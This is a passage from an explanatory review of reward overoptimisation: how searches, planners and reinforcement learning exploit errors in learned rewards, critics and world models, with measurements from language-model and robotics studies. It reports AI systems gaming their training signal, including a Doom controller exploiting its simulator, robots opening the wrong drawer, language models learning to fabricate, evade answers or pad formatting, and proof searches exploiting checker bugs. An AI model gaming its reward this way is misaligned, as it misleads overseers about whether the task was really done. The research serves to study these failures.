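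$C$ can become huge when outputs are long, because a language model writes one token at a time and the probabilities multiply. If training makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes $1.1^{1000}$, or about $10^{41}$, times as likely. Sriraman and Block doubt that it is realistic to assume a fixed limit on the ratio of a good model's probabilities to the starting model's for modern outputs, except when answers are simply right or wrong.

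If the optimised system chooses something that the training distribution never produces, $C$ is infinite. Two learned scores could agree on every possible training example and still differ by any amount on that option. Reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour has a similar limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes consistent improvement from the data alone as impossible when the data omit some states that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would visit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem that, in that case, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data. Any guarantee would need an extra assumption about how scores behave beyond the training examples.

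Good coverage of the best policy is not enough for a planner that simply maximises the learned score. Let $J$ be the expected true reward, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $C^*$ the largest ratio of its probabilities to the training distribution's. Since the planner's choice $\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the learned objective,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le E_{\pi^*}[e] + E_\pi[e] \le (C^* + C)\,E_D[e]$$

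The planner can lose value by underrating the best policy or by overrating the one it picks. Ruling out overrating requires data that covers every policy the planner might pick, because nobody knows in advance which one it will be. Most earlier guarantees for learning from fixed data therefore assumed good coverage of every policy, according to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). That paper presents guarantees that require good coverage only of the best policy.

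Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a bound for best-of-$n$ that also accounts for the benefit of drawing more candidates. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. Let $A$ be the ratio of a good comparison model's probabilities to the starting model's, averaged over the good model's answers. Once $n$ is large enough, best-of-$n$ falls short of the good model by at most a constant times

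$$\frac{R_{\max}\,A\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As $n$ grows, the fraction shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, but the square root grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and they note that the turning point may be impossible to know in practice, especially for an individual prompt.

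Sriraman and Block consider the average reward a poor measure and instead use the win rate, meaning how often an answer beats one from the starting model. They prove that best-of-$n$ is optimal by that measure when $n$ is well chosen, but too large an $n$ still leads to exploitation.

### When does a low average error guarantee a good policy?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question in a setting with finitely many states and actions. It expresses a reward model's average error on the training data as a fraction of the true reward's range, and measures a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

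One of their theorems is reassuring. If the training distribution gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any level of regret above zero, a low enough average error in the learned reward keeps the regret of every policy that is optimal for that reward below that level.

An average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error as large as $\varepsilon/p$ on a combination with probability $p$, so the guarantee depends on the rarest combination. In a wide space, that combination will have a tiny probability, so the average error required for the guarantee can be extremely low.

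Another theorem gives a condition for failure. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least $L$, and the combinations it visits have a total training probability below $\varepsilon$. Then there is a reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ for which this policy is optimal. This model differs from the true reward only on the combinations the policy visits, where it gives the maximum reward. The policy therefore gets the maximum reward at every step, so no policy scores higher. The change affects less than $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, and the error there is at most the full range of the reward.

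A corollary shows that no training distribution is safe at an average error of $\varepsilon$ if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ such bad policies and no two of them visit the same combination. The total probability is 1, so at least one of these policies gets a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. With an average error of 0.1%, a thousand such policies are enough. Collecting more examples of some of them leaves a smaller share for the others.

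Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures remain possible when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, a common practice with language models. All of these negative results are about the worst case. They show that a reward model with a low error can have a disastrous optimum, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces such reward models, and how often.

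### Wide searches with an exact judge

AI systems have searched for mathematical proofs with great success, so a wide action space does not cause the trouble by itself. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are worthless as proofs. The systems that search this space often use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) notes that developers typically train proof-writing models on proofs that Lean has accepted. The checker therefore does the job that a reward model does elsewhere.

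If a learned judge wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a million, a search that submitted ten million invalid proofs would almost certainly get at least one accepted. A correct checker would accept none, however many the search submitted.

In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for 27 years. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs time at least $2^{cn}$, for some constant $c>0$, to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent is of order $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $n$. If such a surprisingly good result had come from a learned judge,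 that would have been a reason to suspect the judge.

The theorem that Lean checks may still differ from the one people intended. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), says that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that readers could compare it with the paper. People need to get only one short statement right for a formal proof, however long the search runs, whereas any of the millions of scores from a learned objective could be wrong in a way that matters.

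This advantage shrinks if the search can fill in part of the statement. *Efficient Proof Generation* gives the example of a problem that asks for all real $x$ with $x^2=4$ and leaves the answer blank. A model can answer "the set of all $x$ with $x^2=4$", and Lean will accept the proof even though the model hasn't solved the equation.

A single project shows the difference between a learned judge and an exact one. *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalises parts of statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three wrongly stated goals that passed several rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples to the statements. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no existing AI system can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language into Lean.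 *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that models can also find bugs in the software around the kernel that make a proof appear accepted without a proper check.

Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison with games. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can list every position and be sure that a rule covers them all. Chess has far too many positions to list, and people often cannot tell which move is best. But a chess program can identify exactly which final positions count as wins, so a stronger search finds better moves without endless corrections. Yudkowsky argues that most real-world domains have too many possibilities to list, and that what people value in them is too complex to write down exactly.

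An exact score does not help if it measures the wrong thing. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the designers wanted short journeys but scored the average speed of the cars, which a computer can calculate without error. Larger networks learned to stop cars from joining the motorway, which kept the traffic already on it moving fast but left the other cars stuck on the slip road.

Even in chess, the exact rule covers only the end of the game. A program that cannot search that far must estimate the value of intermediate positions, and those estimates can be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an early program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If the programmers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge instead.

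## How do planners and other search methods reach the errors?

A search can land on an overrated option using only the scores or the direction in which they rise. Some methods move in that direction, some draw samples and keep the highest-scoring ones, some build a tree of possible futures, and reinforcement learning trains a system to repeat whatever scored well. How quickly they reach errors varies a lot, and in a few experiments they hardly do so at all.

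### Following the slope

A computer can calculate the gradient of a neural network's output, which is the rate at which the output changes with each part of the input. Gradient ascent moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the output fastest, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

The simplest case is a linear score with $d$ inputs, where each input $x_i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$:

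$$S(x) = w\cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

Add a small change $\delta$ of length $r$ to the input, and the score changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The effect is largest, at $r\|w\|$, when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$, because then every part of the change pushes the score up. In a random direction, some parts raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and its typical size follows from

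$$E\left[(w\cdot\delta)^2\right] = \frac{r^2\|w\|^2}{d}$$

A random change of size $r$ moves the score by a root-mean-square amount of $r\|w\|/\sqrt d$, so an aligned change of the same size moves it $\sqrt d$ times as far. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so the factor is 100. The same factor applies to the 10,000 spurious weights in the earlier example, where the total error is about 1 in a random option and 100 under search. An engineer who tested such a score with random noise would see only the small effect.

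An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce them. They tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate on ordinary images. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

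The linear explanation is exact for the first of those models but only approximate for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. The factor of $\sqrt d$ is therefore a rough guide at best for a real reward model. The attack still works because the gradient only has to point towards a worse answer.

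Gradient ascent can also build an input from scratch. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with an image of random noise and adjusted it to raise an image classifier's score for "banana". This didn't work very well until they constrained the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The classifier was trained to tell photographs apart and presumably never learned to give noise a low score.

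Even with the constraint, some of the images revealed errors in what the network had learned. Images for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, and Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected that none of the training images showed a dumbbell without one. More recently, Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99.

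### The score model, the critic and the world model

A planner's search can exploit errors in any of its learned parts. Byrnes's 2023 reply to LeCun illustrates two of them.

The machine can find the film with the strange texture, which exploits the Prosociality Score Model, without access to the model's gradient. It can change a setting in the editing software, watch the result, keep the change if the score goes up, and try another. The score model's weights are frozen, so a trick that works once keeps working, and the machine can build on it. Byrnes considers the film itself fairly harmless until the machine notices that people might want to switch it off.

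A planner compares plans that it has only simulated, and some of them are unlike anything in its stored experience. If the critic mistakenly gives one of these an unusually good score, the planner selects it. The planner might compare thousands of simulated plans before it acts once, so the search can reach an error in the critic without any trial in the real world.

The film does produce the score that the machine predicted, so experience confirms the choice and the critic learns to recommend similar ones. With the strange plan, experience can still correct the critic, unless the damage is irreversible.

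A third possibility is that the world model predicts the wrong outcome. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained a controller inside the imitation and tested it in the real game, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting. It could also move in a way that made fireballs disappear after they had begun to form.

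Ha and Schmidhuber could make the imitation less predictable by raising a setting called the temperature:

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the simulation had learned nothing useful. Adding noise to the simulation made exploiting its errors unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge, but too much noise made the simulation hard to learn from. The controller also had an unusual advantage, because it had access to the simulation's internal memory as well as its pictures.

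*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI systems, including systems that gamed their training signal or broke the intended limits of their training environment. Anecdotes like these show that exploitation happens, but we can't estimate from them how often, because nobody collects the runs in which a planner worked as intended.

### How often do planners exploit a world model?

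Several recent experiments measure this in simulated robot and navigation tasks. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, and a world model predicts how that list will change after each action. The planner looks for a sequence of actions whose predicted final list is closest to the goal image's list. Researchers can then run the plan in the simulator and compare the predicted distance to the goal with the real one.

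Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared a planner that follows the gradient with one that uses the cross-entropy method, which draws many random action sequences, keeps the best few, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. On 50 maze problems, the gradient planner steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the real one. The cross-entropy method reduced both, with almost no gap between them. When the planners could act, look again and replan, the gradient planner solved 68% of the maze problems and the cross-entropy method 92%. The figures were 76% and 92% for pushing an object, and 80% and 82% for getting past a wall.

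Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations. Following the gradient can lead the planner into states that were absent from the world model's training data. The gradient may also be unreliable, since the model is trained only to predict the next state accurately, which doesn't directly constrain how its predictions vary with the action. The second explanation fits their results better, because extra training data from the planner's own attempts did not close the gap, while training on deliberately perturbed examples narrowed it.

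Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme version of this problem in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*. Their planner adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as the actions. When it followed the gradient with respect to a state, it could find a tiny change to that state that made the world model predict reaching a distant goal in one step. To prevent this, they ignored that part of the gradient and followed only the part for the actions. LeCun co-authored both papers, so the people building such planners know about the problem.

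Gradient planning doesn't always have this problem, however. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a gradient planner that outperforms its gradient-free equivalent, helped by an uncertainty term and the reuse of earlier plans.

Sampling is also less safe than the maze results suggest. Tian and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method with 300 candidate plans per round and executed the current plan after every round. On a task where the agent must go through a door in a wall, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The cost predicted by the world model kept falling over the standard 30 rounds, so the planner was replacing plans that worked with plans that failed but had a lower predicted cost.

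Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted cost difference between pairs of candidate plans was real. The average was 85% after 10 rounds but only 44% after 20. Presumably the early rounds remove plainly bad plans, and the remaining plans are similar enough in true quality that further selection depends mostly on the prediction errors.

The trouble on the wall task was traced to a mistake in the data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far per action as it moved in the images. The world model therefore learned to underestimate the effect of an action, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. With corrected positions, the final plans succeeded 82% of the time. Bad data can't be the whole explanation, though. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, 97% of the planned actions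 were within the range of the training data, but the final plans still failed on 16% of the problems the planner had solved at some point during the search.

Seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. One of those six used the cross-entropy method on a maze task with the same type of world model that Agrawal and colleagues used, and it lost none, so the two papers' results are consistent where they overlap. Replanning also hides many failures. When the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds, the success rate on the wall task was 88%.

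### Tree search with a critic

Programs for board games often use Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It estimates that position's value, then updates the average value of every move that led there. It visits moves with high averages more often, although a bonus for neglected moves keeps it from settling on a few too early. If the program overrates a position, the averages of the moves leading there rise, and it searches that whole branch more.

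Averaging gives some protection against this. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. In Go and Gomoku, averages over several positions were much more accurate than single values, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Averaging wouldn't help if the estimates were all too high or all too low. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) describes a less favourable case, in which a program learns from limited recorded data and its search can enter regions the data don't cover. The errors then compound as the search goes deeper.

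*Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement. It studies the draft in Heroes of the Storm, an online game in which two teams take turns choosing five heroes each from a pool of 90. A network trained on 1.94 million drafts estimated each team's chance of winning, and a tree search chose heroes to maximise that estimate. In 63% of the search's teams, some combination of three heroes had appeared together fewer than 25 times in training, compared with 5% of human teams. The search also chose the same few combinations repeatedly. One trio, seen 13 times in training, was the rarest in about a third of the search's teams that contained such a rare combination.

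The network's estimates were no less accurate for rare teams than for common ones. In 260,539 later games between people, Segan and colleagues found that 92% of the advantage the network attributed to combinations of heroes showed up in the results for rare teams, and 87% for common ones. The clearest error was an ordinary winner's curse. Among the tenth of teams whose combinations the network rated highest, its estimates were about 1.45 percentage points too high, whether the teams were rare or common. In simulated versions of the game with known true values, a search using the true values did 1.6 points better than one using the learned values.

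This is good evidence that unfamiliar teams are not always overrated. It is weaker evidence about the teams the search chose, because people picked the rare teams in the later games, and the simulations depend heavily on a few trios with very little data.

The result also depended on careful handling of the data. In another version, the statistics given to the network for each training game included the outcome of that game. The network became overconfident, and a search against it raised the network's score while the scores from independently trained models fell.

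### Maxima in Q-learning

So far the critic's errors have come from training on limited data. Some ways of training a critic also push its estimates upwards. In Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The maximum picks out the action with the highest estimate, so it suffers from the optimizer's curse. The inflated value then becomes part of the target for the previous state, and so on backwards.

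A simple case shows how far this can go. Suppose every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. Each state has three actions that lead to the same next state, and every update leaves an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum of three such errors averages 0.85, as before. If $B$ is the average estimate once it has settled down, then

$$B = \gamma(B + 0.85), \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{0.85\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

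With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average estimate is about 84, although every action has a true value of zero. With thirty actions, it is about 200. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but aren't predictions for practical systems, which use various tricks to reduce the bias.

When an agent acts on an inflated value estimate, it gets less reward than predicted, and training on that result corrects the estimate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, explain how a planner can interrupt this process. They studied TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead and uses a critic to estimate the value of what follows. The planner chooses the actions that go into the training data, but the critic's targets depend on what a separate, faster policy would do. If the critic overrates an action that only the fast policy would take, the planner may never try it, and the error goes uncorrected.

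Lin and colleagues found that TD-MPC2's critic overestimated values by 15% on a task with 4 action dimensions, such as the joints of a simulated robot. It overestimated them by 231% on a task with 36 dimensions, and by 2,159% and 746% on two tasks with 61. This is consistent with wider action spaces making overestimation worse, but there were only four tasks, they differed in other ways too, and the overestimates on the two 61-dimension tasks were far apart.

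*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) added the same kind of planner to a system that normally works without one. Performance fell on 16 of 17 tasks, and the exception was the task with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 did better with its planner than without it on 12 of the same 17 tasks, even though its world model was only about as accurate as the other system's. Taking the lowest estimate from ten critics reduced the overestimation and recovered most or all of the lost performance, which suggests that overestimation was the main cause.

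They also point out that a planner can fail simply because it never finds the good option. If each step has ten possible actions and only one exact sequence leads to a reward, 1,000 random plans have a 63% chance of including that sequence when it has three steps. With ten steps, the chance is one in ten million. Even a perfect model and a perfect critic would not prevent this failure.

### Reinforcing whatever scored well

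Reinforcement learning against a learned reward needs neither the reward's gradient nor a world model. It can train the policy to regularly exploit an error that best-of-n would find only occasionally, and later attempts are then sampled from that changed policy.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this in robots in *CriticHack*. They started with a policy that could sometimes open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and trained it further against Robometer, a published reward model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. They used the simulator to check the true outcome, which Robometer had no access to. They counted a wrong-object failure whenever the robot failed at the task and opened the upper drawer instead.

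Over five training runs with the visual reward model Robometer, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete replaced Robometer as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Another visual reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced much the same pattern as Robometer.

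Two common checks would have missed the problem. The success rate went up, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. That figure was high because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

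The mathematics of the training explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training maximises the average reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each possible performance $\tau$ a probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is large, so that the policy moves only a little, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. With $1/\beta = 2$ and every attempt assigned the average reward for its type, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-object failures. The trained policies had about 27% and 25%. Opening the wrong drawer could become more common without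 scoring higher than success, because it scored well above attempts in which the robot got nowhere.

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. In one arrangement with a similar-looking decoy, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and right ones 0.55, and training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, they predicted that wrong stacks would not increase, and training eliminated them.

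The drawer results also held on a physical robot arm. The initial policy made wrong-object failures in 8.3% of 120 trials, policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and policies trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%. Success still rose under both kinds of training. In a restricted version of the simulated drawer task, training could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise that the policy uses to generate its actions. One training method concentrated on the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Under that method, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell.

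## How large is the effect when language models are trained against learned rewards?

Measuring overoptimisation requires two scores for each answer: the learned score that the system maximises and the true one. Fitting a curve takes a great many answers, and asking people to score them all would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which has 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

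At first, both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell.

### The two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, and let $R$ be the gain in average gold score. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

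$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the errors lower it later. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

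The best-of-n curve has a slope of $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The maximum score occurs at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, although one caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. The peak is fairly flat, so stopping at half or one and a half times $d^*$ still gives 75% of the maximum gain.

The whole gain is lost at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Few people would run best-of-n that far, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the gold score peaked at about 150 candidates, it would return to zero at about 25 million candidates under the formula.

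For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. It falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the small model's score instead of the KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

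Larger reward models gave higher peaks. $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from the smaller $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the extremal mechanism. On this reading, $\beta$ measures how badly the reward model performs outside the range of its training data, and larger reward models perform less badly there.

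Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the language model had little effect on how much the two models compared exploited the reward model. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a better gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the learned score and the gold score was almost the same. This is some evidence that a more capable model doesn't necessarily exploit the same reward model more. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often exploited their hand-written scores more.

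*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* extends the measurement to newer models and much more data. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its learned reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons $M$ ranges from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, the paper runs best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 candidates and records the highest gold score reached at any $n$.

That peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, then 500 times as much data, the full range of the experiment, would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form is uncertain, but linear and square-root growth in $M$ both fitted much worse. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the preference labels. In the theory behind the curve,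 growth is slow because comparing $M$ pairs cannot help much more than picking the best of about $2M$ random answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows just as slowly.

### How much can a gold model tell us?

Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected, with increasing numbers of candidates, for the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates | Selected answer, in brief | Learned score | Gold score |
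| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten candidates, the search chose the right answer, but with more it chose a tornado. The last row is also odd, because the gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge. A single riddle proves little, and averages over many prompts are much smoother, but this score is a reminder that the gold model is also a learned objective.

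The experiment therefore measures how far one reward model departs from another, and leaves out any difference between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even perfect agreement with the human labels would not have prevented that behaviour. They also warn that reward models may share errors. If the gold model overrates an answer for the same reason as the small one, the error appears as a real gain, so the true effect could be larger than the curves suggest. A gold model can also underrate strange answers, which would make the measured fall too steep.

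Maths problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are known. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a network to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct. They then generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one the network ranked highest. Accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, so the peak is not just a result of using a gold model.

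The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model directly on human comparisons, making the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset. This win rate followed the same curve as in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

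### Half of the gain, and what it consists of

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each was trained against a Qwen reward model and, separately, against a Llama one. Two larger reward models, averaged together, provided the gold score. Wang and colleagues put both scores on the same scale and calculated

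$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in learned score}}$$

which is 0 if the whole gain is real and 1 if none of it is. Above 1, the answers have become worse.

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%. It depends heavily on when training stops. In one run it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600, because the gold score stopped improving around step 370 while the learned score kept rising.

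The gold score hardly fell, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty on KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs. On average, then, the extra optimisation was mostly wasted but did little damage.

However, the results vary a lot around this average. Wang and colleagues also asked the models factual questions, and questions about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, novels and towns.

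| Model | Share of gain not real | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, with Qwen reward model | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, with Qwen reward model | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, with Llama reward model | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
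| Llama, with Llama reward model | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons, but their errors differed. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident details, true or not. The Llama one gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and the models trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. One of them answered 35% of the factual questions correctly before training and 2% after, even though its average gold score on ordinary prompts rose.

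Wang and colleagues describe the models in the middle two rows as learning to fabricate, which is a little strong because both already invented details most of the time before this training. The change under the Llama reward model is much larger. Training against it also reduced fabrication, though mainly by making the models avoid answering.

Neither reward model gave noticeably lower scores to answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold score for such answers was much lower. Despite this error, training left these answers about as common as before, probably because agreeing scored no higher than disagreeing, so there was nothing to reinforce. A bad answer has to score higher than the alternatives for training to make it more common, so a reward model's failure to penalise it may not be enough.

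Some of the unearned gain came from presentation. When a Qwen model was trained against the Qwen reward model, formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for about 35% of the unearned gain by the end of training. Best-of-n with the same two models had no such effect, so the policy learned to add formatting during training. In another pairing, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens, and longer answers were associated with about 30% of the unearned gain. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in three larger published models, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common when developers trained these models on human-style preferences, then stayed flat in a later stage that used checkable rewards.

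### Weddings, apologies and flattery

Outside controlled experiments, most of the evidence comes from accidents. Dharna and colleagues retell one from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team trained an early GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored extremely well, and the language model ended up steering text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt. The fault may have been in rewarding only positive sentiment, rather than in the reward model, since people might also rate a wedding party as very positive.

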